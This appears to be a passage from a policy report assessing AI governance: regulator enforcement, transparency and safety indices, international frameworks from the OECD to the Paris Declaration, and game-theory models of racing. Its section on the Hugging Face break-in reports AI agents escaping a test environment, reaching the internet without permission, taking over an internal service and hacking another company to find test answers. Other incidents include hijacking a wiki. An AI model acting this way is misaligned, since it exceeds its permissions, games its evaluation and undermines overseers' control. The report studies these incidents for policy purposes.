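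The AI Act avoids some of these problems. The AI Office has sole authority over the rules for general-purpose models (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026), so a developer cannot benefit from basing itself in a country with a lenient regulator. An appeal to the EU's courts does not automatically suspend a Commission fine, and companies normally have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. The AI Office also supervises only a few dozen developers, whereas Spain's data protection regulator alone received 15,128 complaints in 2022.

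## Comparing effect

A regulator that fines a developer has enforced a rule, but the rule has an effect only if developers behave differently because of it. They might publish more about their models, test and protect them better, or cause less harm with them. Disclosure is the easiest change to observe, because anyone can read what a company publishes. Changes in safety practice and harm are harder to observe, because most safety practice happens inside the company and the worst harms are rare.

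### Why effect is harder to establish than compliance

An auditor can check compliance against a company's records, but measuring a rule's effect requires an estimate of what the company would have done without it. For factories, researchers can make that estimate by comparing those under the rule with similar ones outside it. Frontier AI developers have no good comparison group because there are few of them and most sell worldwide. The EU's rules, for example, cover an American company's models in Europe just as they cover a French company's.

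Careful companies are also more likely to sign up, as probably happened with the White House commitments. A company can produce a document without changing anything else. If the developer of the vulnerability-finding model writes down the tests it has always run, outsiders learn what those tests are, but the model is no safer.

Harm is hardest to measure because chance strongly affects small numbers. Suppose AI agents escape from test environments twice a year on average, each time independently. Even if a new rule did nothing, there would be a 41 per cent chance of no more than one escape in the following year. A rule that requires companies to report incidents can also make the figures look worse, because officials learn of incidents that companies used to keep quiet.

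### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Since 2023, researchers at Stanford and other universities have scored leading developers on 100 indicators of openness, such as whether they disclose their training data and how people use their models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the third edition.

| Edition | Companies | Average score | Who compiled the information |
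|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | The researchers |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | The companies |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Seven companies; the researchers for the other six |

Much of the rise in 2024 came about because the researchers invited developers to submit reports. On average, each developer disclosed previously unpublished information relevant to about 17 indicators. No law required this, so a request backed only by a published ranking seems to have increased disclosure.

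The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added indicators, made several others stricter and scored four companies for the first time, including xAI and DeepSeek. Any of these changes could lower the average without any company becoming more secretive. But Anthropic and Mistral submitted reports in 2024 and did not in 2025, which was a real loss of cooperation. Rankings are less sensitive to stricter scoring than averages are, and among the six companies in all three editions, Meta fell from first to last.

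The 2025 scores cannot show whether the EU's AI Act improved transparency. All thirteen models came out before August 2025, so the Act gives their developers until August 2027 to comply. California's SB 53 was not yet in force. The scores are more useful as a baseline for later editions.

Even those editions may miss part of the laws' effect, because a public index cannot count disclosures that only officials see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which examined thirteen developers' public reporting, warns that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly favour private disclosure. California, for example, requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

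### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers safety practice as well as disclosure. The institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation, collected public documents and companies' answers to a survey on 37 indicators. Seven experts each decided how to weigh the evidence and graded nine companies in six areas. The institute then averaged their grades.

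| Company | December 2025 | July 2026 | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | B- | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | D | F |
| xAI | D | F | D | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | D- | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | D- | F |

The last two columns give grades from the July edition. Every company did better at sharing information than at existential safety, which concerns plans for keeping very advanced AI under control. This fits the view that rules and public pressure change what companies publish more easily than what they do, though existential safety may also be harder to achieve.

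The changes over time are less informative. Four companies' overall grades fell and one rose, but OpenAI's 2.28 was just short of the 2.3 needed to keep its C+. The index gives no reason to think safety practice improved in the first half of 2026.

Some changes in company safety policies do coincide with new rules. The institute notes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as American and European deadlines approached. It also found that, over the same period, the first four had weakened or dropped promises to pause development. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) takes this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had a lasting replacement.

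Mistral, a French company, came last, but this is weak evidence about the Act's effect. The EU's rules also cover the American companies at the top of the table, and the AI Office could not enforce them until two months after the index stopped collecting evidence. The institute says that the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba largely reflect China's regulatory environment. If reviewers give companies credit for being regulated, their grades are not independent evidence that regulation works.

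### The Hugging Face break-in

The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how several rules worked in one case. OpenAI (2026) reports that it was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off. The agents broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

OpenAI had several warnings, according to its later technical report. In late May an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June a security tool raised an alarm, but the staff on call advised that the test need not be stopped. On 5 July the company found that agents had taken control of an internal service. It repaired the service and resumed hacking tests two days later. Agents got out again on 8 July and compromised parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July.

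Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) announced the intrusion on 16 July. By then the company had told law enforcement but did not know whose agents were responsible. OpenAI says another internal alarm on 19 July led it to contact Hugging Face the next day, when the two companies connected their investigations. This conflicts with the account in which OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face contacted it. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

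European officials heard about the incidents sooner. Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, quotes a Commission official as saying that OpenAI and Anthropic had both informed the Commission before their incidents became public. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three organisations during tests. The official's statement contradicts Brando Benifei's complaint that the EU found out from a blog post, although members of the European Parliament may have found out that way.

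Several rules and commitments already applied to OpenAI.

| Instrument | Status in July 2026 | Relevant requirement |
|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | Recommendation | Systems should be robust, secure and safe |
| Seoul commitments | OpenAI had signed | Assess risks throughout development |
| American voluntary review | Framework unfinished | None unless a developer took part |
| California, SB 53 | In force | Follow the published framework; report critical incidents within 15 days |
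| EU AI Act | Duties in force, but no enforcement until 2 August | Reduce systemic risk; report serious incidents without undue delay |
| Technical standards | Apparently none for containing a model during a hacking test | None specific to such tests |

California's law came close to covering the incident. Skadden's *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model* (2025) lists unsupervised cyberattacks and escape from a developer's control among the dangers the law names. But the attack caused far less harm than the law counts as catastrophic.

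Lawyers disagree about whether the EU AI Act required OpenAI to report this incident. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that it did, but that developers may not have to report future incidents. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) argues that the duty probably didn't apply, because the Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. The question is harder because two models were involved. OpenAI says that an internal research model did most of the hacking, but the other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was already available in Europe, as DIGITAL SME's *After an AI broke into Hugging Face* points out. If only an unreleased model had escaped, the developer would have a stronger argument for not reporting it.

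The reporting duty probably made little difference to what the public learned. Hugging Face had already announced the attack, and OpenAI would have struggled to hide its part for long. The duty may have given the Commission an earlier or fuller account, but OpenAI might have briefed officials anyway.

None of these rules prevented the break-in. They may have prevented others, which nobody can observe, but OpenAI missed the early warnings of this one despite its safety framework, public promises and legal duties.

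### What changed after the break-in

OpenAI made its largest changes before the AI Office could fine anyone. By 25 July it had stopped the hacking tests, cut the research environment's internet access and shut down the research model. It later extended automated monitoring of models' reasoning to training and testing, and severe alerts go to staff at any hour. The company says this monitoring would have raised an alarm more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. It acknowledged that some of the new controls would slow its research.

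The incident is the most likely cause of these changes. The agents had also attacked OpenAI's own systems, so the company had a selfish reason to act, much as chemical firms did with accidents. Other companies added pressure. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports growing calls for fuller disclosure three days after OpenAI's announcement, although OpenAI had already promised a technical report.

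The Commission's powers made more difference to what officials could learn. In October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal requests about their incidents. The AI Office had found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). Uuk reports that in a further request in November, the Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

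These questions go well beyond what a transparency index can measure, because the Commission can demand evidence about conduct inside a company. It is not yet known whether the questions will change safety practice.

Two other OpenAI incidents show how much depends on the threshold for reporting. In one, the company's agents took over a disused German wiki and wrote about 18,000 posts there. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* notes that outside researchers discovered the takeover, not OpenAI or the AI Office. OpenAI filed a report, but the Commission would not say when. In the other, the RubyGems incident, OpenAI had filed no formal report when Euractiv asked the Commission about it in September (*OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). The Act does not make entirely clear how serious an incident must be before it must be reported.

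### Before-and-after studies of binding rules

The frontier AI laws are too new to have a long record, but researchers have studied similar rules in other fields. American states passed laws at different times requiring companies to tell customers about data breaches, so researchers could compare states with and without them. Sasha Romanosky, Rahul Telang and Alessandro Acquisti (2011) estimated that these laws reduced identity theft from data breaches by about 6 per cent. Disclosure rules can therefore reduce harm, though the effect may be modest. However, customers who hear of a breach can cancel a card or watch their accounts, while few people could do much after hearing that an AI agent had escaped.

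An effect can also fade. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg (2023) tracked how many outside technology firms, such as advertisers, popular websites allowed to collect data on European visitors. The number per site fell by about 15 per cent just after the GDPR took effect in 2018, but returned to its earlier level by the end of that year. Measuring only the first month would have overstated the law's lasting effect.

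New York's RAISE Act will not provide as clean a comparison as the breach laws did. Most developers it covers already follow California's similar law and are unlikely to run separate safety programmes for each state.

### What regulation costs innovation

Estimates of the AI Act's cost vary mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how many systems it covers. In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank sceptical of technology regulation, predicted that the Act would cost Europe €31 billion over five years and cut investment in AI by almost 20 per cent. It drew on a study for the European Commission, but the researchers who carried out that study objected that their figure of about 17 per cent in extra costs applied only to high-risk systems at companies with none of the required safeguards in place. The Commission expected 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems to be high-risk.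 If a tenth of AI spending went on such systems, even the full 17 per cent would add only 1.7 per cent to the total.

These were forecasts, and they did not cover the duties for frontier models. Studies of the GDPR measure what happened after a law took effect, and some find large negative effects. Rebecca Janssen and colleagues (2022) found that about a third of the apps in Google's app store disappeared after the GDPR and that launches of new apps fell by half. Mert Demirer and colleagues (2024) compared European companies with similar American ones and found that after two years the European companies stored 26 per cent less data. Some of that reduction was intended, so not all of it is lost innovation.

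The frontier rules should affect far fewer companies than the GDPR, which applied to millions of businesses, including app makers with no legal staff. California's strictest duties apply only to very large developers, and delay will probably cost them more than paperwork. A month of extra testing could cost a leading developer far more than the staff who write its safety framework, but a test that prevents another break-in could save money for both the developer and the potential victims.

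### The evidence at each level

| Approach | Disclosure | Safety practice | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical guidelines | Little direct evidence | No detectable change in two experiments | Unknown |
| Company promises | Several frameworks published just before the Seoul deadline | Some new safeguards, but weaker promises to pause | Unknown for AI; fewer accidents but not less pollution in the chemical industry |
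| Voluntary flexible regulation | Officials learn more, but the public may not | Changes under informal government pressure | Unknown |
| Binding flexible regulation | Fuller frameworks as deadlines approached; answers to official requests | Too early to tell for frontier models | Unknown for AI; modest reductions from some rules in other fields |
| Technical standards | Little direct evidence | Better legal compliance at certified American factories, but not at Mexican ones | Unknown for AI; lower toxic emissions in some American studies |

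The evidence of an effect is strongest for disclosure, because companies repeatedly published documents shortly before a deadline. The clearest changes in safety practice followed specific shocks, such as the Hugging Face break-in or the American export controls on Anthropic's models. Ethical guidelines have the weakest record at this level, although the experiments tested only brief exposure to a code of ethics.

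All the evidence on harm comes from other fields, and it applies best to AI where companies and victims face similar incentives. To measure harm from frontier models directly, researchers would need a count of escapes and near misses that does not depend on each developer's judgement of what is serious. Neither California's law nor the AI Act provides one yet.

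## International frameworks and their results so far

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor is the closest thing to a count of AI incidents that is independent of developers. It uses software to search the world's press for reports of AI causing harm or nearly doing so, so it finds only what journalists have heard about. It could have picked up the attack on Hugging Face once Hugging Face announced it, but not the earlier warnings that only OpenAI's staff saw.

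The monitor is one product of the international frameworks that governments have built since 2019. These frameworks differ in who belongs, what members are expected to do, who checks compliance, what happens after a breach and what results they have produced. Almost none penalizes a breach, so they differ most clearly in their results.

### OECD monitoring

The OECD tracks how governments carry out its AI Principles. It publishes governments' descriptions of their own policies in an online observatory and compares them with the principles in periodic reviews. By 2023 the observatory held about a thousand policies from some 70 jurisdictions.

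An official can use the observatory to look up how other countries handle a problem such as facial recognition. It is much less useful for finding out whether the policies work, because governments supply the descriptions and an unfunded strategy counts as much as a law. A government that ignores the principles risks only criticism from other members.

### Company reports under the Hiroshima Process

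The G7, a group of seven rich democracies, began the Hiroshima AI Process under Japan's presidency in 2023. That October it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with eleven actions for organisations that develop advanced AI. The actions include testing for risks before and after release, publishing what a system can and cannot do, and protecting model weights.

In February 2025 the OECD opened a reporting scheme for the code. Any developer can fill in a questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security, incident handling and the labelling of AI-generated content, and the OECD publishes the answers. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, but not Meta or xAI. At least seven were Japanese, which suggests that encouragement from a company's own government influences whether it takes part.

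The OECD analysed the twenty reports in September 2025 and found that large technology companies described more advanced ways of managing risk than the others. Testing by deliberate attack was common, but tools for tracing AI-generated content were mostly limited to some of the larger firms. Nobody had previously asked so many developers in so many countries the same questions.

The quality of the answers is harder to judge because companies write them in their own words and the OECD does not verify them. A developer can complete much of the form from policies it has already published, and there is no penalty for describing its testing vaguely. The developer of a model that finds software vulnerabilities could truthfully report that it tests for cyber risks without revealing what the tests found.

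Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026), which summarises a discussion among policy specialists, mentions an updated version of the scheme that uses additional data sources. The people running the scheme also want more organisations to adopt the OECD's existing incident categories. If companies and governments did so, researchers could add up incident reports across countries, which they cannot do while each country counts different things.

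### UNESCO's country assessments

UNESCO's Recommendation applies to states, and UNESCO follows up mainly through its Readiness Assessment Methodology. A government works with UNESCO and local experts to answer a long list of questions about the country's laws, research, education, economy, infrastructure and public attitudes. The result is a published report with recommendations. By 2025 more than 70 countries had started or finished an assessment.

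Chile was one of the first countries to complete UNESCO's AI readiness assessment. Its government then updated its national AI policy and sent Congress an AI bill in 2024, and UNESCO presents both as results of the assessment. The assessment probably helped, but the bill sorts AI systems by risk in much the same way as the EU's AI Act, so Chile might have written a similar bill without it.

The assessments are most useful to governments with few AI specialists. They examine a country's preparedness and provide little information about any particular company or model. A government can accept the report and ignore its recommendations. The United States was not a UNESCO member when the Recommendation passed in 2021. It rejoined in 2023 and has since given notice that it will leave again at the end of December 2026.

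### The summits from Bletchley Park to New Delhi

Britain hosted the first in a series of AI summits at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Each host country chooses the guests and the theme, and there is no permanent secretariat to check what happens between meetings.

| Summit | Who backed the main declaration | Who did not | Other results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the United States and China | No major AI power | International AI Safety Report |
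| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders); 27 countries and the EU (ministers) | China | Company safety commitments; plans for a network of institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China | United States, Britain | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 88 countries and organisations, including the United States and China | No major AI power | Company pledges on usage data and testing in more languages |

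The Bletchley declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. The Paris text gave more space to access, jobs and the environment. Britain, which had started the summit series, refused to sign it, saying it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not adequately address national security. The United States, which had also not signed in Paris, signed the New Delhi declaration, but that text concentrated on spreading AI's benefits and relied on voluntary cooperation. More governments have signed over time without promising more on safety.

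The summits' by-products have lasted better than their declarations. Governments at Bletchley commissioned the International AI Safety Report, in which about a hundred experts led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio summarise the evidence on risks. Its first full edition appeared in January 2025 and its second in February 2026. Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in the week of the Bletchley summit. Britain already had a government task force doing similar work, so the summit probably hastened its institute more than it caused it. The measurement network that now runs joint tests grew out of the Seoul meeting.

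### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, and is separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI is the first AI treaty meant to be legally binding. States outside Europe, including the United States, Canada and Japan, helped to negotiate it. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the EU signed on the first day.

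The convention requires states to keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must assess risks, make sure people can challenge decisions that seriously affect their rights, and consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban. The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. It also mostly exempts research on systems not yet in use.

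Negotiators disagreed most about private companies. The treaty's rules apply in full to public authorities and to companies acting for them. For other companies, each state must declare whether it will apply the same rules or take "other appropriate measures" that address the risks in line with the treaty's purpose. A state that chose the second option might only issue guidance to the private developer of a vulnerability-finding model, if it could argue that guidance was enough. If an intelligence agency used the model, the treaty might not apply at all.

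Ratifying states must create or name a body to oversee compliance at home, and must report to a conference of all the parties within two years and periodically after that. The conference can discuss a state's record and make recommendations, but the treaty creates no court and sets no fines. People could still benefit in countries whose judges apply treaties directly or whose parliaments write this one into national law.

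Signing a treaty shows that a state intends to join, but the state is bound only after it ratifies the treaty and the treaty enters into force. The convention enters into force about three months after it has five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In its first year it received more than a dozen signatures and no ratifications. The Council of Europe has also produced a detailed method for assessing an AI system's effects on human rights, which governments and companies can use before the treaty enters into force.

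### The UN panel and dialogue

A General Assembly resolution of August 2025 created the UN's two AI bodies. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reviews evidence, and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments and others together to discuss it. The resolution asks the panel to be relevant to policy without prescribing it.

The United Nations chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Bengio and the Philippine journalist Maria Ressa co-chair the panel. The United Nations says the members serve in a personal capacity, but their appointment was political. The General Assembly approved the list in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay voting against.

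The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. It covers seven areas, from the science of AI to its effects on economies, security, human rights and children. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), the report warns that current safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The specialists in the Brookings discussion saw much common ground between the panel's report and the International AI Safety Report, including on jobs, biological risks and the weakness of methods for measuring risks before release. UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "Do not wait" (UN News, 2026), a political conclusion that the panel's mandate leaves to others.

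A government that distrusts a report commissioned at a British summit may find the UN panel's report easier to accept, because every UN member state had a vote on the panel. That may justify having two scientific reports, even though their subjects overlap and Bengio is involved in both. However, in Tech Policy Press, Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and colleagues argued that the preliminary report does not establish the panel's independence.

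The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants, including over 60 ministers and delegations from 163 countries. More countries attended than have signed any AI summit declaration, though attending commits a government to less than signing does.

The United Nations' *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward* explains that the resolution set up the Dialogue for discussion and for sharing good practice. The Dialogue was therefore never likely to produce rules. Its main result is the two chairs' summary of points on which views seemed to converge, such as closing the gap between countries with and without AI infrastructure, protecting children and building expertise. Guterres asked for more, including "red lines" that AI must not cross.

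According to Brookings, governments in the consultations ranked help with building their own capacity first, while nearly every other group ranked safety first. A government with no data centres and few AI researchers has good reason to put capacity first. With these priorities, a negotiation among all UN members would probably begin with money and access and reach the testing of frontier models later. The panel has a three-year mandate, but the Dialogue has permission to meet only once more, which leaves little time for either subject.

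### The Paris Declaration of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced a more specific text than any of the summits had. The French government calls the text the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, and the Dutch government calls it the Paris Declaration. It is separate from the statement that Britain and the United States refused to sign in Paris in 2025.

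The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists nine governments (Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Synthesia). The declaration remains open to others, and the lists have changed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), from the day before, lists only six governments, without Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. It also lists a tenth company, the Japanese developer Sakana AI, and four civil society groups, including Bengio's organisation LawZero.

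The signatories agreed to build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. The framework would be supported by shared technical standards and test methods, and would focus mainly on cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of human control. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and create a public repository, which could hold test results and instructions for red-teaming. These steps could help with the inconsistent scores that the measurement network found in its joint tests.

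The declaration calls for rapid alert systems and for countries to classify incidents in the same way. Companies and governments would share timely information about serious cyberattacks, failures of control and other warning signs of serious harm. That last category could include near misses, which California's law leaves out. But the signatories only "recognize the value" of strengthening the reporting they already do and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". Governments make a firmer promise to provide confidential channels for whistleblowers.

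Developers commit to disclosing their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to having mechanisms that can shut down a model's operations, including during training and internal use. The Hugging Face attack began in an internal test, so the shutdown commitment covers the stage at which it started. But a shutdown mechanism helps only if someone uses it, and OpenAI's staff let testing continue after an early alarm.

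The promise also covers only operations the developer controls. A company that has published a model's weights cannot switch off the copies on other people's computers. The declaration mentions the related danger of abliteration, which means editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but includes no specific measures against it. Several of the companies that signed the declaration publish or host open models.

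The wording on outside testing is weaker than the wording on shutdown. Developers commit to supporting independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with their existing arrangements. The developer of the vulnerability-finding model could sign, keep its present testing policy and plausibly claim to have complied. Signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, but this adds little where the authorities have set none. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft are all American companies, and no US federal law yet sets such standards for frontier models.

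In September, seven weeks before the Paris text, leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. The Paris text shares many of the same concerns and appears to cite that call as part of its groundwork, but contains neither demand. The September text was probably bolder because companies did not have to sign it.

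The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Declaration, and xAI is not on the lists of signatories. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. The French AI safety group CeSIA complained that the declaration lacks enforcement power, and it sets no shared limits on acceptable risk. Nichols (2026) adds in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that it is unclear how anyone will enforce the commitments.

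The official versions of the declaration differ on verification. The French and Dutch texts list it among the matters that need immediate results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website omits it. The declaration does moderately well on Floridi's test for whether something is a step towards law or a substitute for it. It gives developers and governments separate responsibilities and calls for some publication of results, but it has no review date and no timetable for a binding successor.

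### The proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to bring the missing powers into an agreement through the G20, whose members include the United States, China and the EU. Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*, reports that Prime Minister Andy Burnham first described the plan in September 2026, presenting Britain as an "honest broker" with good relations on all sides. On 30 November he named it the Manchester Compact and said that Britain would seek agreement on it during its G20 presidency in 2027.

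Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out four guardrails:

- people can tell when AI is going wrong and can step in;
- developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly;
- independent experts can check how developers manage risks;
- AI serves good purposes, such as medicine, and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the experts might be embedded inside AI companies, according to the transcript in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026). He quoted a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which believes, with great uncertainty, that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. The institute is due to publish details of new international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

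The compact is still a proposal. EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) notes that no other government has to accept it, and Burnham called the four principles the start of a conversation. It has no draft text, so it is unclear who would check compliance or what penalty a breach would carry. Liam Byrne, a member of the committee, asked whether the companies would go along with the principles, and said that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an outside evaluator's published evidence about its work. Burnham answered that people in the industry had told him governments needed to intervene.

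The G20 would solve the membership problem, but it works by consensus, so the United States or China could insist on weaker wording or block the compact altogether. The Carolina Principles, which G20 ministers supported in September, are an example of the light-touch text the group may prefer.

### Which frameworks have produced more than text

| Framework | Who belongs | What it asks | Who checks | What follows a breach | Results so far |
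|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles | More than 40 governments | Follow broad principles | OECD reviews of governments | Peer criticism | Policy database; incident monitor |
| Hiroshima Process | G7 governments; companies that volunteer | Follow a code and report on it | Readers of the reports | Nothing | 20 company reports in the first round |
| UNESCO Recommendation | UNESCO's member states | Follow principles; assess readiness | The government, with UNESCO | Nothing | Assessments begun or finished in over 70 countries |
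| AI summits | Governments the host invites | Varies by summit | Nobody | Nothing | Scientific report; help in creating institutes and their network |
| Council of Europe convention | States that ratify | Protect rights, democracy and the rule of law | National bodies; conference of parties | Recommendations; possibly national courts | Assessment method; no ratifications in its first year |
| UN Panel and Dialogue | All UN members | Take part in discussion | Not applicable | Not applicable | Preliminary report; one meeting and a summary |
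| Paris Declaration | Nine governments, nine companies | Share tests and alerts; disclose risks; be able to shut models down | Nobody named | Nothing stated | Text only |
| Manchester Compact | Proposed for the G20 | Four guardrails | Undecided | Undecided | Proposal only |

The OECD, the Hiroshima Process and UNESCO have produced new data. The summits and the UN have helped create scientific bodies and testing institutes, which have staff and continue working between meetings. The main declarations from Paris in 2025 and New Delhi have produced little beyond their texts. The November declaration is less than a month old, so it is too early to group it with them.

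Twenty-nine countries signed an agreement in July 2026 to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and plans to host in Shanghai. The Brookings participants thought it offered no clear commitments, and noted that no Western country had joined. An organisation can have a headquarters and staff without placing any obligations on its members, so founding one is not always a better result than agreeing on a short text. The OECD's definition of AI, for example, has mattered a great deal.

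None of the results in the table is evidence that a developer made a model safer because of an international framework. The closest are the company safety frameworks that followed the Seoul summit. The data could still help produce such evidence. For example, if the same companies answer the Hiroshima questions every year, researchers will at least see which practices spread and which disappear.

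### The case for declarations

Defenders of declarations argue that officials who negotiate a weak text agree on vocabulary and learn what other governments will accept, so they can act faster when an accident or an election makes a stronger agreement possible. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights had no binding force when the General Assembly adopted it in 1948, and two binding treaties based on it followed in 1966. But those treaties took effect only in 1976, 28 years after the declaration, and few people who worry about frontier models think governments have that much time.

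AI governance has a faster example. Within about two years of the request for safety frameworks at the Seoul summit, California, New York and the EU's Code of Practice had made such frameworks part of how companies meet legal duties. This only partly supports the defence, because legislators could have copied the frameworks that a few developers already had, and the binding rules came from individual jurisdictions rather than an agreement between states.

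The declarations did not become more demanding between Bletchley and New Delhi, which suggests that they were not leading towards a treaty. The Paris Declaration is more demanding, but it has the support of nine governments, compared with 88 supporters for the New Delhi declaration.

In *Managing the Evolution of Multilateralism* (1998), George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued that a group which starts with a few committed states and admits others later can reach deeper cooperation than one which starts with everybody. Reluctant states that join later have to accept the existing rules, which they would have diluted if they had helped to write them. On this view, Britain might do better to strengthen the Paris text with willing states before taking it to the G20.

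The argument assumes that the first members can achieve something useful alone. The nine governments that signed in Paris have limited power over the leading developers, most of which are American or Chinese. The signatures of OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft partly make up for this, because a company can build a shutdown mechanism or share an alert without its government's permission, though it can also stop without breaking any law. The shared repository will be an early test, since anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies have added results.

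## Obstacles to agreeing on global standards

A government gives up far less by publishing test results in a shared repository than by delaying a powerful model while a rival continues developing its own. Agreements on testing and agreements on restraint tend to fail for different reasons, which simple two-player games illustrate.

### Matching formats and holding back

Suppose the United States and China each choose between two formats for testing models and reporting the results. Each prefers the format its own testers know, but both gain if they can compare results. In each cell of the table, the first number is the American payoff and the second is the Chinese payoff. The numbers are invented.

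| | China uses format A | China uses format B |
|---|---|---|
| **US uses format A** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 |
| **US uses format B** | 1, 1 | 2, 3 |

This is a coordination game. The United States prefers format A and China prefers B, so the two governments may argue for years about which to adopt. Once they have agreed, neither has a reason to leave, so the agreement doesn't need inspectors or fines. For example, if both use A and China switches alone, its payoff falls from 2 to 1.

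Deciding whether to slow a release for safety can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by not slowing down, although both would prefer that both slow down.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **US races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever China does, the United States gains a point by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back.

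A promise to hold back changes this only if breaking it brings a large enough penalty. As with a company facing a fine, the chance of detection multiplied by the penalty must be at least 1 point, the gain from racing. If each side has a one in four chance of detecting a breach, the penalty must be at least 4 points, as much as a country gets when it races and the other holds back.

No world authority can impose that penalty, so the other side has to, perhaps by restricting trade or ending its own restraint. Suppose the game repeats, and one breach makes both sides race in every later round. A government that cheats gains 1 point now and loses 1 in each later round, so it has no reason to cheat if it values all the later rounds together at least as much as the present one. The threat does not deter a government that expects a single decisive round, after which the winner stays ahead permanently,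 because it expects no later rounds in which it could be punished.

The payoffs change if both sides fear the same disaster. Suppose they agree that if either of them races, there is a 10 per cent chance of an accident that would make each of them lose 20 points. Each side's expected loss from an accident is then 2 points in every cell where someone races.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
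| **US holds back** | 3, 3 | −1, 2 |
| **US races** | 2, −1 | 0, 0 |

Each side now does best to hold back if its rival does, since 3 is more than 2. It still does best to race if its rival races, because the danger exists anyway and holding back would also leave it behind. Restraint can therefore last without penalties, but only if each side trusts the other enough. With these numbers, the United States should hold back if it thinks China is more than 50 per cent likely to do so. If a second racer added as much danger as the first, holding back would be best whatever the rival did.

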